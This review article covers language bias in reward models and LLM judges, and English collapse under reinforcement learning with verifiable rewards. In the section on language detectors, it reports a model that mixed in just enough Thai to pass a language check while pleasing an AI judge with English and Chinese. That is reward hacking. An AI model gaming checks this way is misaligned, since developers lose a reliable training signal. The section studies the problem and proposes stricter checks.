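Of the 23 languages, English had the lowest average score across the reward models and Greek had the highest. Languages with a smaller share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, generally scored higher. The rank correlation between share and score was −0.81, where −1 would mean a perfectly reversed order.

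The reward models differ more than their average suggests. The table gives each model's average score over chat, harder chat, reasoning and safety. Zhou, Resck and colleagues normalised the scores to make the models comparable.

| Reward model | English | Lowest language | Highest language |
|---|---|---|---|
| URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | −0.30 | French, −0.67 | Hebrew, +0.93 |
| BTRM-Qwen-2-7B | −0.46 | Chinese, −0.81 | Greek, +0.33 |
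| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | −0.15 | Indonesian, −0.40 | Korean, +0.55 |
| Skywork-Reward-LLaMA-3.1-8B | −1.24 | English, −1.24 | Greek, +0.76 |
| Average of the four | −0.54 | English, −0.54 | Greek, +0.54 |

English comes last in only one of the four, and that one's very low English score accounts for more than half of the average. Skywork-Gemma scores English highest on reasoning. The broader tendency to favour lower-resource languages is more consistent than English's rank, though Indonesian is an exception.

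The prompted judges showed a similar but weaker tendency. Their average grade was 3.71 for Hindi, 3.25 for English and 3.20 for Italian. Two other judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, also graded lower-resource languages more generously.

These differences matter when a developer accepts every answer above a fixed score. For each model and type of task, Zhou, Resck and colleagues used the median score as the threshold for all languages. The share of accepted answers then differed between languages by up to 43 percentage points, and by up to 34 even where pairwise accuracy was above 95%.

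In one example, a user asks why free speech leads to hate speech. The better answer challenges the premise, while the worse one accepts it. Skywork-LLaMA scores the better answer higher in both English and Ukrainian. But it gives the worse answer −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, so any cutoff between those scores would reject the English version and accept the Ukrainian one.

Zhou, Resck and colleagues suggest that chat models might learn to earn higher rewards by switching language. They did not test this, and it doesn't follow from their measurements, because they translated the prompt along with the answer. The difference in the example has two parts:

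r(x_uk, y_uk) − r(x_en, y_en) = [r(x_uk, y_uk) − r(x_uk, y_en)] + [r(x_uk, y_en) − r(x_en, y_en)]

The first bracket compares a Ukrainian and an English answer to the same Ukrainian prompt. The second compares the same English answer to two different prompts. A chat model in RLHF can change its answer but not the user's prompt, so only the first difference can reward switching languages. The full 8.08 points could come from the second bracket, which the Bradley-Terry model does not constrain.

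The result is also harder to interpret because Zhou, Resck and colleagues scored only the rejected answer from each pair, to avoid too many scores near the maximum. If a reward model fails to detect a mistake in a Greek answer, it gives that answer a higher score even without a general bonus for Greek. Scoring the preferred answers too would help separate these explanations, since a general bonus should raise their scores, while a failure to detect quality should lower them. Translation may also have changed the mistakes. Zhou, Resck and colleagues describe the translations as professional human work, but Gureja and colleagues produced them by machine and had people check them.

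### Uncertainty as a possible cause

Zhou, Resck and colleagues suspected that evaluators give higher scores when they are less certain what good text looks like. They measured uncertainty as the total negative log-probability of an answer under the reward model's base model. Languages with higher uncertainty did get higher rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.81.

But uncertainty doesn't fully explain the pattern. An answer's language still helped predict its score after controlling for uncertainty. Within a single language, answers to chat prompts usually scored lower when the model was more uncertain about them. If uncertainty itself raised scores, it should have done so within languages as well as between them.

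Subtracting a separate constant for each language reduced the gap in acceptance rates by 60.9% on average. The rest of the gap remained because scores are more spread out in some languages than in others, and because some answers gain more from translation. The c in the derivation can vary from prompt to prompt, so a single number per language is at best an approximation.

*CroCo* (2026) reports a more even pattern for another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, whose scores have similar averages and spreads across languages on answers from two multilingual chat models. These answers are not translations of one another, so similar averages don't show that the reward model treats languages equally. If a chat model writes worse answers in one language, an even-handed reward model should give them lower scores. *CroCo* uses the scores only to rank answers within a language, so an offset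 between languages doesn't affect the rankings.

### Changing only the language of the answer

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing the difference that matters in RLHF. It introduces CARB, a benchmark of 8,576 prompts in ten languages. Each prompt has one culturally appropriate answer and three inappropriate ones, and the reward model has to pick the appropriate one.

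The strongest language varied by model. Qwen3-235B, which had the best overall average, scored 71.5% in English and 83.4% in German, while a reward model built on Llama 3.1 70B did best in English, at 77.5%. The questions differ between cultures, so these figures don't isolate the effect of language.

For that, Zhang, Chen and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and translated only the answer. They took 100 prompts per language about everyday cultural knowledge and had five reward models score each answer in all ten languages. They turned the change in score, Δ, into a measure of consistency:

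consistency = exp(−k |Δ|)

The constant k controls how quickly consistency falls as the score changes. Consistency is 1 when the score doesn't change and approaches 0 as the change gets larger.

All five reward models had low consistency for most prompt languages. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which looked even-handed in *CroCo*, was most consistent for Chinese prompts. Two others, built on Llama 3 and Gemma 2, were most consistent for English prompts. Zhang, Chen and colleagues call these patterns biases towards Chinese and English, and suspect that they reflect the main languages of each model's pretraining data.

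The label "bias" may be misleading here because the formula uses the absolute size of the change, so a 2-point fall and a 2-point rise give the same result. High consistency for English prompts means that the score changes little when the answer is in another language, not that English answers score higher than Korean answers to Korean prompts.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues write in their discussion that a mismatch between the languages of the prompt and the answer invariably lowers the score, because reward models typically train on matching pairs. If this holds generally, it counteracts the danger in the worked example, since an answer that switches language would lose reward. A reward model can strongly prefer matching languages even when its training loss leaves the offset undetermined.

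One study treats sensitivity to the answer's language as a weakness and compares it with sensitivity to cultural content. The best reward models' scores changed more when the researchers replaced a central cultural concept than when they translated the answer, while weaker models' scores changed more with surface features. But a lower score for a Spanish answer to a Chinese question isn't necessarily an error, since many users would want that penalty. Another problem is that the test for prompted judges uses the probability that the judge would write the answer itself, which translation can change without changing how good the answer is.

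Training judges with reinforcement learning to write out culturally specific criteria before choosing an answer reduced the influence of surface features, including language. It also raised a 7-billion-parameter judge's CARB score from 62.6% to 78.8%.

### Judges choosing between languages

Automated judges can also compare two answers directly. Developers use the results as preference labels for training, but few researchers have checked them outside English. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of computational linguistics papers, found 650 that mention such judges and only 33 that use them in multilingual or low-resource settings.

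*Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on multiple-choice questions in English and 14 other languages. For each question, the judge saw one correct and one incorrect answer, one in English and the other in another language. It was told to ignore the language and had to choose one answer, as ties were not allowed.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues measured the judge's preference for English as its accuracy when the English answer was correct minus its accuracy when the answer in the other language was correct. If these accuracies are 90% and 60%, for example, the preference is 30 points, and the judge chooses English in 65% of comparisons even though the English answer is correct in only half of them.

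When the question was in English, most judges favoured English answers. When it was in the other language of the pair, the judges differed. Aya Expanse, Cohere's multilingual chat model, still favoured English in almost every pair. M-Prometheus, a judge trained on multilingual evaluations, nearly always favoured answers in the language of the question. An older version of Prometheus favoured English for some languages and the language of the question for others.

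M-Prometheus shows that a judge can be trained to evaluate several languages without developing a preference for English. Zhou, Luo and colleagues note that the Prometheus models trained only on comparisons within a language, which don't prevent a model from scoring one language consistently higher than another. They also tested whether judges simply choose text that is more predictable to them. Predictability correlated only weakly with the verdicts, and language still mattered after they controlled for predictability, especially for Yoruba.

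In *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, Yin (2026) had four judges compare English answers with their Chinese translations. Each judge saw 419 pairs in both orders, making 838 comparisons, and could call a tie.

| Judge | English wins | Chinese wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.6% | 15.0% | 82.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.7% | 1.8% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 4.3% | 92.6% |
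| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.7% | 3.7% | 95.6% |

Most verdicts were ties, as they should be when the content is the same. In the rest, every judge picked the Chinese version more often. The imbalance is clear for Claude, at about 126 wins to 22, but for Gemini it is about 36 to 26, which could be chance. The test didn't vary the language of the instruction, so it doesn't show whether the judges favour Chinese itself or whichever language the instruction is in.

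Yin also had the judges choose between a better and a worse answer to the same instruction, first entirely in English and then in Chinese or a mixture of the two. The judges changed their verdicts in 10.7% to 14.4% of cases, but judges are also inconsistent within a language. Claude changed 14.2% of its verdicts when the material switched from English to Chinese, and 13.6% when only the order of the English answers changed.

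Accuracy gives better evidence of a language effect than changed verdicts do, because random inconsistency alone wouldn't lower accuracy systematically in one language. All four judges were most accurate in English, and GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy fell from 78.8% in English to 72.8% in Chinese. An AI model made the translations, so some of the loss could come from translations that blurred the difference between the answers. Even with 19 suspicious items excluded, 9.1% to 13.8% of verdicts still changed.

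### Why the results point in different directions

Judges can give higher scores to lower-resource languages, but *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) found that their verdicts were particularly inconsistent for those languages. The study had five judges assess parallel material in 25 languages, using only correct reference answers. Agreement across languages averaged about 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

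Kappa can make judges look less consistent than they are when nearly all their verdicts are the same. On one set of questions, GPT-3.5 correctly accepted 97.7% of the answers but had a kappa of only 0.14. These figures imply that its verdicts in any two languages agreed about 96% of the time.

Studies may disagree about the direction of judges' bias partly because they use different kinds of answers. A mistake about a correct answer can only lower its score, but a mistake about a flawed answer often raises it. A judge that understands Telugu poorly could therefore seem harsh towards Telugu in Fu and Liu's test and generous in a test that uses flawed answers, even if it has no consistent bias for or against the language.

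The studies also differ in which language they change and which verdicts they allow.

| Study | Language of the prompt | Answers shown | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou, Resck and colleagues | Changes with the answer | One flawed answer | Score |
| Fu and Liu | Changes with the answer | One correct answer | Yes or no, or a score |
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | Stays fixed | One answer in ten languages | Score |
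| Zhou, Luo and colleagues | English or the other language | One correct, one incorrect | Forced choice |
| Yin | Stays fixed | The same answer in two languages | Choice or tie |

A forced choice can make a weak tendency look strong. If a judge has almost no preference between two answers but always defaults to English when forced to pick, it will choose English every time. Allowing ties would hide the same tendency. Yin's answers also had identical content, while Zhou, Luo and colleagues' judges had to recognise a correct answer in a language they might barely understand. Their choice of the English answer may partly reflect poor comprehension of the other one.

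The direction of any language preference therefore depends on the evaluator, the language of the question and the quality of the answers, and the evidence doesn't support a uniform bias towards English. Many evaluators judge quality more accurately in English, but that doesn't necessarily mean they give English answers higher scores. To predict the effect on a particular chat model, developers would need to test its reward model on equally good answers to the same prompt in different languages.

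### What could determine the offset

Zhou, Resck and colleagues recommend balancing preference data better across languages and normalising rewards by language during RLHF. Balanced data should help a reward model judge quality in more languages, but it won't determine the offset between languages' scores if both answers in each pair are in the same language. Normalising scores by the language of the answer would remove any bonus for switching languages, but also any justified penalty for answering in a language the user didn't want.

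Preference pairs with responses in different languages directly determine the offset between languages, but someone has to decide how to label them. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines specify a penalty for each kind of language mismatch. Labels that follow these guidelines reflect NVIDIA's rule, so they can't show which language people would choose on their own.

No published experiment appears to have asked human labellers to compare equally good chat answers in different languages. The closest evidence concerns which language suits a particular user. In *Do LLMs Speak the User's Language?*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 25 Korean–English bilinguals descriptions of users and asked them to select suitable answers. The researchers expected the answer to be mainly in the user's first language. If the user had native command of both languages, they expected it to follow the main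 language of the question.

Of the bilinguals' 1,948 selections, 70.6% fitted this rule, and the share was 81.4% for users with limited command of their second language. The participants were choosing for imagined users rather than rating answer quality, so their selections can't serve as a human baseline for a reward model. But the selections suggest that the right offset depends on the user as well as the prompt.

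The language readers prefer may also depend on the material. In *Lost in Translation* (2025), bilingual readers whose native language was Tamil or Arabic preferred English for heavily annotated charts but their native language for explanations in full prose. Neither result transfers directly to chat answers, which can contain both technical labels and long explanations.

A direct test would show bilingual readers a question with the same answer in two languages, let them choose the version they prefer or call a tie, and then repeat this with the question in the other language. The Bradley-Terry model could convert their choices into a difference in reward score between the two versions. For example, if readers chose the Korean version over the English one 88% of the time, a reward model trained on those choices would learn to score the English version about 2 points lower for that prompt.

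## How reinforcement learning changes the language of written reasoning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has no reward model, so the score can't introduce a learned preference for one language. The checking program accepts a correct answer whatever language the reasoning is in. Even so, several teams have trained models this way on problems in Ukrainian, Arabic or French and ended up with models that reason in English.

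### How a reward for correct answers selects a language

Suppose a model attempts a Ukrainian problem eight times. It reasons in Ukrainian six times and gets three answers right, and it reasons in English twice and gets both right. Each correct answer earns 1 point, so the average reward is 0.625, and GRPO compares each attempt with that average.

Each English attempt is 0.375 above the average, as is each of the three correct Ukrainian attempts, but each of the three wrong Ukrainian attempts is 0.625 below it. These differences add up to +0.75 for English and −0.75 for Ukrainian. Training therefore shifts probability towards English, although nobody has labelled English as better.

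The same effect can be written as a formula. Let p be the share of attempts in English, and let a_E and a_U be the accuracy in English and Ukrainian. The expected reward is p × a_E + (1 − p) × a_U. If a single adjustable number s sets the share, with p = σ(s), the slope that training follows is

dE[r]/ds = p (1 − p) (a_E − a_U)

The last factor sets the direction of the switch, based only on which language gets more reward. The speed also depends on p(1 − p), which is about 0.01 when 1% of attempts are in English and 0.25 when half are. A switch should therefore start slowly, become up to 25 times as fast and then level off. This is only a rough guide, because a real network has billions of adjustable numbers.

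An attempt that reaches the token limit before giving an answer counts as incorrect and receives no reward, so training can also make the model use a language less because it gets stuck more often when reasoning in that language.

### One model before and after reinforcement learning

In *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) followed Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model from Alibaba, through further instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. They tested every version on the same 70 competition problems in English, Chinese, Spanish, French, Arabic and Russian. Each prompt was entirely in one language and included an instruction to reason in that language.

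The model attempted each problem 16 times. Li and colleagues count an attempt as delivered if the answer is correct, at least half of the reasoning trace's segments are in the requested language, and the trace finishes. A trace doesn't finish if it reaches the limit of 24,576 tokens or gets caught in a loop.

When asked to reason in the five languages other than English, the released model solved 90.6% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, but only 35.7% with a reasoning trace in the requested language. More than 99% of traces were in the requested language for Chinese and Russian, but at most 0.1% were for Spanish, French and Arabic, where the model reasoned almost entirely in English. In the larger Qwen3-8B, the share for Russian was also low, at 34.6%.

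Li and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 43,218 worked solutions, divided about equally among the six languages. Another model had translated the non-English solutions from English. Average language adherence rose from 39.8% to 99.4%, but accuracy on a single attempt fell from 76.2% to 61.4%.

Tuning on English solutions alone lowered English accuracy by about as much, so the translations probably did not cause most of this loss. Li and colleagues suspect the new solutions overwrote some of the extensive mathematical training the released model had already had.

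Tuning also made the model get stuck repeating itself. The share of unfinished traces rose from 4.7% to 21.1% in the five languages, while in English it fell from 6.8% to 3.2%. In one Arabic trace, the model wrote the same sentence 442 times.

The reinforcement learning started from this tuned model and used 16,754 mathematics problems spread over the six languages. The algorithm was PPO, which compares each reward with a prediction from a second network instead of a group average. There was no KL penalty. Li and colleagues used three rewards, where C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and ℓ is a score from 0 to 1 for how much of the trace is in the requested language:

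R_corr = C

R_add = 0.7 C + 0.3 ℓ

R_gate = C (0.7 + 0.3 ℓ)

The table gives the reward for traces that are wholly in or wholly outside the requested language.

| Answer and language of the trace | R_corr | R_add | R_gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, requested language | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct, another language | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Wrong, requested language | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Wrong, another language | 0 | 0 | 0 |

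A wrong answer in the right language thus receives a reward of 0.3 under R_add and 0 under the other two. One training run used R_corr throughout, and the other used R_add for 200 steps and then R_gate. All three rewards came with the same penalty for traces close to the token limit.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Correct, one attempt | Trace in requested language | Unfinished | Delivered, one attempt | Delivered, 16 attempts |
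|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 76.2% | 39.8% | 4.7% | 28.6% | 35.7% |
| After multilingual SFT | 61.4% | 99.4% | 21.1% | 60.2% | 84.6% |
| After RL with R_corr | 60.5% | 8.7% | 0.3% | 5.0% | 15.4% |
| After RL with R_add, then R_gate | 60.1% | 99.8% | 0.5% | 60.0% | 81.7% |

Both runs almost eliminated unfinished traces, but in the run that rewarded only correctness, the model went back to reasoning in English. That run delivered no Spanish, French or Arabic solutions, and the share of Russian problems delivered within 16 attempts fell from 82.9% to 7.1%. Chinese held up better, at 70.0%. But adherence averaged only 8.7% across the five languages, so at most 43.5% of the traces for Chinese problems can have been in Chinese.

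The two runs also differed in length, batch size and token limit, and Li and colleagues did each run only once. Those differences are unlikely to account for the 91-point gap in adherence, so the result is good evidence that the language term kept this model from returning to English.

The evidence that this term must depend on correctness is weaker. During the R_add phase, wrong answers received between 44% and 82% of all reward at the recorded steps, and Li and colleagues switched to R_gate to stop this. But the model saved at the end of the R_add phase solved 83.4% of the problems within 16 attempts, slightly more than the 81.7% solved after R_gate.

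A likely reason is that a bonus has little effect once every attempt receives it. If all traces are already in the requested language, R_add gives each of them 0.3, but PPO subtracts the expected reward, which cancels the 0.3 and leaves only the 0.7 for correctness to distinguish them. Accuracy on the contest problems monitored during training rose from 5.0% to 17.2% in the R_gate phase, but that phase also added hundreds of training steps.

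Gating also weakens the incentive to stay in the target language when problems are hard. Under R_add, switching to English increases the reward only if it raises accuracy by more than 43 percentage points, while under R_gate it does so if English accuracy is more than 1.43 times as high. Under R_gate, a model that solves 60% of problems in Arabic would therefore need to solve about 86% in English to benefit from switching, but one that solves 10% in Arabic would need only about 14%.

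The model did not learn from the language reward to reason in whatever language a user names. When Li and colleagues gave the final model English problems and asked it to reason in another language, it complied at most 2.5% of the time for Chinese, Spanish, French and Arabic, and 9.2% of the time for Russian. In the training data, the problem and the request were always in the same language, so a model could earn the full reward by reasoning in the problem's language and ignoring the request.

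### Cross-lingual collapse

An earlier paper, *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025), named the return to English "cross-lingual collapse", in which the reasoning drifts towards the language that dominated pretraining while accuracy rises. The researchers used GRPO to train three small chat models on translations of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and rewarded only correct answers. They measured the share of words in the language of the prompt.

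| Model and language | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words in that language before | Words in that language after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B, Ukrainian | 7.4% | 45.2% | 75.8% | 0.3% |
| OLMo 2 1B, Thai | 2.5% | 29.7% | 81.7% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Ukrainian | 53.8% | 70.9% | 82.9% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Thai | 58.3% | 74.6% | 94.2% | 84.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Ukrainian | 34.8% | 39.7% | 98.8% | 99.3% |
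| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Thai | 36.6% | 68.3% | 87.2% | 8.3% |

OLMo 2, whose pretraining was mostly in English, collapsed in all five languages tested. Llama and Qwen mostly kept reasoning in Chinese, Japanese and Korean when tested in them, but Llama collapsed in Ukrainian and Qwen in Thai. The researchers link collapse to how little text a language has in pretraining. That fits the broad pattern but doesn't explain why the two models differ on Ukrainian and Thai. Llama's accuracy rose almost as much in Thai, where it mostly kept to the language, as in Ukrainian, where it collapsed, so higher accuracy doesn't always require a switch to English.

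In Llama's Ukrainian run, the switch to English came abruptly, between about steps 100 and 250, and accuracy jumped at the same time. The formula predicts roughly this pattern. Changing how the model samples its attempts during training gives better evidence for the mechanism. With nucleus sampling at 0.8, unlikely English openings rarely came up, so training had few English successes to reinforce. The share of Ukrainian words stayed at 81.9%, and accuracy reached 64.2% instead of 70.9%.

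Training on harder problems can also make a model switch languages. Qwen still wrote 94.0% of its words in Korean after training on GSM8K alone, but only 14.5% when the researchers added harder problems. Its accuracy in Korean on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, was 27.1% after training on GSM8K alone and 46.7% with the harder problems added. Instruction tuning on Korean solutions to the same mix of problems kept the reasoning in Korean, but accuracy reached only 30.9%.

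Much of the gain seems to come from applying English ability to prompts in other languages. Before training on Chinese problems, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 solved 46.4% of the test problems in both English and Chinese, and another 35.8% only in English. After training, it solved 79.7% in both languages and 9.9% only in English. The model improved greatly on Chinese prompts, mostly on problems it could also solve in English.

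The researchers tried three ways to keep Llama's reasoning in Ukrainian. One gave a bonus of up to 0.5 points in proportion to the share of Ukrainian words, and another gave a fixed 0.5 points if at least half the words were Ukrainian. The third discarded attempts that were mostly in English and sampled new ones. All three kept the share of Ukrainian words between 82% and 88%, but accuracy reached only 62% to 64%. Llama thus kept roughly half of the 17-point gain it had made when trained on correctness alone.

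Both bonuses reward wrong answers in Ukrainian, as R_add would. Discarding English attempts doesn't reward them, but the score still fell by 7.1 points, compared with 8.4 and 8.8 with the bonuses. Rewarding wrong answers can therefore explain only a small part of the loss, and the rest came from this model reasoning better in English.

### Why the 2026 experiment found almost equal accuracy

Li and colleagues found no such loss. Their two runs ended at 60.5% and 60.1%, although one model reasoned mostly in English and the other almost never did. The unfinished traces help explain why the results were so close.

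After instruction tuning, about 60% of the non-English attempts were delivered, 21% were unfinished and 18% were finished but wrong. After the reinforcement learning run with the language reward, 60% were delivered and 39% were finished but wrong. Among finished attempts, the share delivered fell from about 76% to 60%. The model had learned to stop, but in aggregate, wrong answers had replaced the loops. A wrong answer takes less compute than a loop of thousands of tokens, but it may mislead a user more easily.

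Neither run improved on the 61.4% accuracy of the model it started from. In the collapse experiments, reasoning in English could raise Llama's score because the model began at about 80% on English problems and 54% on Ukrainian ones. Li and colleagues' model had already been tuned on long solutions in every test language, and its accuracy in English fell during that tuning. Returning to English reasoning did not restore the released model's 76.2% accuracy.

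The run that rewarded only correctness may have returned to English because English traces were more likely to finish. At the start of reinforcement learning, the model failed to finish 3.2% of its traces on English problems and about 32% on Arabic ones. If English traces finished as reliably on Arabic problems as on English ones, they would have received more reward early in training, even if the model was no better at mathematics in English. The switch could already have happened by the time both models had learned to finish their traces.

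English traces were rare at that point but still common enough to matter. Each step used 32 problems with eight attempts at each, so if 0.6% of non-English prompts produced a trace in the wrong language, there would be about one such trace per step. Li and colleagues don't report rewards by trace language during training, so this explanation remains untested.

With only 70 problems, the test could also miss a difference of a few points. Another experiment on Qwen3 models did find one. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared several rewards in French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai. The table gives averages over these languages for models built on the 8-billion-parameter base model and tested on competition problems.

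| Training | Accuracy | Reasoning steps in the prompt's language | Correct, with at least 90% of steps in that language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for correctness only | 40.0% | 7.3% | 0.1% |
| Small bonus for the language of the whole response | 31.8% | 98.2% | 30.2% |
| M-Thinker, a language reward plus an AI judge | 38.8% | 93.6% | 34.0% |
| Progressive code-switching | 38.3% | 97.6% | 37.1% |

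Rewarding correctness alone again produced English reasoning. Adding the simple language bonus lowered accuracy by 8.2 points here and by 6.1 points in a 4-billion-parameter model. Part of this drop may come from the limit of 4,096 tokens per response during training. Li and colleagues found that the same text takes up to 1.31 times as many tokens in other languages as in English, so a tight limit can cut off an otherwise good solution.

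Progressive code-switching loses much less accuracy. It first tunes the model on English solutions in which 30% of the lines have been replaced by translations. During reinforcement learning, a correct answer earns a small bonus if enough of its lines are in the target language, and the required share rises in stages from 10% to 95%. When Wang, Liu and colleagues dropped the stages and instead increased the reward with every additional line in the target language, the model switched sooner but became less accurate. The accuracy lost by keeping a language therefore depends partly on how quickly training requires the model to use it.

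### Mixing languages within a trace

Some models mix languages within a single reasoning trace instead of switching completely. The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its developers noticed this mixing during reinforcement learning and added a language-consistency reward, which favours words in the target language. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) note in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* that the reward lowered accuracy.

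To find out where language mixing comes from, Li, Xin and colleagues compared finished models from different training stages on Chinese versions of the MATH500 problems. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 base model mixed in English on 14.8% of the problems, and the version with instruction and preference tuning did so on 8.8%. QwQ-32B-Preview, a related model trained with verifiable rewards, mixed in English on 77.4%. On English problems, it used Chinese only 0.6% of the time.

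These figures suggest that instruction and preference tuning suppress language mixing and that reinforcement learning brings it back. The DeepSeek models fit this pattern less well. DeepSeek-R1 mixed languages on 27.1% of the problems, but R1-Zero, a sister model trained without the language reward, did so on only 10.9%. The researchers suspect this is because they always took the most likely token when generating text. They call the link between reinforcement learning and mixing preliminary, since the models they compared differ in more than one stage.

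Researchers tested the effect of mixing languages by blocking all English words while QwQ-32B-Preview reasoned about Chinese problems. The restriction lowered the model's accuracy on MATH500 by 5.6 percentage points but raised it on fill-in questions from the Gaokao, China's college entrance examination.

The 5.6-point drop measures the effect of forbidding English in a model that had learned to rely on it. The drop might be smaller for a model trained to reason in Chinese. Blocking English also removes useful technical terms. The English word "undefined", for example, is a single token and less ambiguous than the usual Chinese equivalents, which take two.

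Some language switches seem to help reasoning while others harm it, so Li, Xin and colleagues trained a small network to predict the effect of each switch and used it to block or force individual switches. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.6 points on MATH500 and 2.9 on the Gaokao questions, though the Gaokao gain varied widely between test splits.

*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) found that models mixed languages most when the prompt was in neither English nor Chinese, and more on harder problems. Their final answers still mostly stayed in the user's language. On logic puzzles in Hindi, which has less training data, restricting the reasoning to the Latin alphabet raised accuracy by 44% to 115% in relative terms, while restricting it to the Hindi script gave the worst results.

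The models in the Hindi test had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Wang, Lange and colleagues found that such models mixed languages more than they had before this training. Mixing can therefore spread through instruction data. The developers of Olmo 3 tried to prevent this kind of spread with their Chinese-character filter.

Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, studied language switching in reasoning traces from 17 models and 23 languages. Answers were correct more often when the switched words had the right meaning, and less often when the switches came at irregular intervals. How natural the mixture sounded made no significant difference. They controlled for the model and the difficulty of the question, but a correlation can't show whether erratic switching causes errors or is a sign that the model is already failing to solve the problem.

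### Checkers that reject correct answers

The checking program may favour some languages over others. The simplest kind accepts an answer only if it matches the stored solution character for character, and models format their answers differently in different languages. Zhou, Jiang and Zhou (2026), in *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR*, compared this kind of checker with one that recognises equivalent ways of writing a number. They used grade-school problems in English, Japanese and Chinese.

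| Model | Correct English answers rejected | Correct Japanese answers rejected | Correct Chinese answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5% | 14.3% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.2% | 64.2% | 7.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.2% | 9.0% | 8.4% |

Qwen3-8B usually put its Japanese answers in angle brackets, writing "<18>" instead of "18". The brackets accounted for 307 of the 308 correct Japanese answers that the checker rejected. The model answered correctly 94.8% of the time in English and 75.0% in Japanese, but it would have earned a reward only about 83% and 27% of the time. The gap between the two languages was therefore about 20 points in accuracy but 56 in reward. With the other two models, the checker's errors penalised English most.

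Training compares attempts at the same problem, so a lower reward on Japanese problems does not in itself teach a model to reason in English. If every answer to a Japanese problem has brackets, every attempt scores zero and the model learns nothing from it. But if only the attempts with Japanese reasoning have brackets, training reinforces English reasoning even when all the answers are correct. Zhou, Jiang and Zhou did not measure whether formatting depends on the language of the reasoning.

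The errors are mostly easy to fix. Comparing numbers instead of strings would recover about 95% of Qwen3-8B's rejected Japanese answers. Asking for a plain number also nearly eliminated the difference between languages, although Japanese accuracy remained lower.

### Satisfying the language detector

A language reward depends on a program that identifies the language of a reasoning trace, and a model can learn to pass this check without writing readable text in the target language. Wang, Liu and colleagues found this when they reproduced M-Thinker, which checks the language of the response as a whole and uses an AI judge to reward reasoning that agrees with the model's English reasoning.

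In one example, the model solved a Thai problem in a jumble of Thai, English and Chinese. The detector labelled the text Thai with over 99.9999% confidence. Wang, Liu and colleagues believe the model used English and Chinese to score well with the judge, and just enough Thai to pass the language check. They saw no such problem with the simpler bonus, which used the same kind of check without a judge.

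Stricter scoring suggests that the behaviour in this one trace was widespread. Raising the required share of lines in Thai or another target language from 80% to 95% cut M-Thinker's rate of correct and consistent answers from 38.2% to 22.9%, but cut the rate for progressive code-switching only from 37.9% to 34.3%.

Checking each line separately leaves another loophole, since a model could put its English reasoning into one very long line. The longest lines grew under progressive code-switching. In French, they averaged 223 tokens, up from 178 with the correctness-only reward. But the detector assigned at least 96.7% of these lines to the right language, and a second model found mixed languages in at most 1.6% of them.

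Even a trace that passes every check shows only which language the model writes in. Wang, Liu and colleagues compared models' internal representations of other languages with those of English. In the middle layers, the representations were about as close to English in the model trained with progressive code-switching as in the one that reasoned in English. The two models differed mainly in the upper layers, which turn representations into words. Training may therefore have changed the language of the written reasoning more than the computation behind it, though similar representations could also mean that the model handles all its languages in a shared form.

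## Which English, and whose views, post-training favours

Post-training may affect which variety of English a model writes (*colour* or *color*, for example), how well it understands speakers of different varieties, and whose opinions its answers resemble. Most of the evidence comes from comparing released models, not from controlled training runs, so it supports causal claims less strongly than the evidence on language confusion does.

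### American English in data, tokenizers and answers

*How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* compares American English with British English, from training data to finished answers. The researchers compiled 1,813 word pairs, of which 1,538 differ in spelling, like *center* and *centre*, and 275 are different words, like *elevator* and *lift*.

In six pretraining collections, the American form accounts for an average of 73% to 87% of occurrences across British-American spelling pairs and 61% to 75% across vocabulary pairs. In 21 post-training sets, the averages are 89% and 76%, so post-training data is somewhat more American than most pretraining data. Because the counts ignore context, *lift* is classed as British even in "lift the lid".

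Most tokenizers also use fewer tokens for American forms. GPT-4o's tokenizer uses an average of 2.21 tokens for the American word in a vocabulary pair and 2.57 for the British one. The gap is much smaller for spelling pairs, where the averages are 2.65 and 2.77. Developers normally fix the tokenizer before pretraining, so post-training can't explain these gaps. A developer's nationality doesn't explain them either, since StableLM 2, a model from a British company, splits every word on the list exactly as GPT-4 does.

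To classify whole answers, the researchers built a measure called DiAlign. It cuts a text into overlapping sequences of two to five words and looks up how often each sequence g appears in American and British books:

LR(g) = log₂(f_US(g) / f_UK(g))

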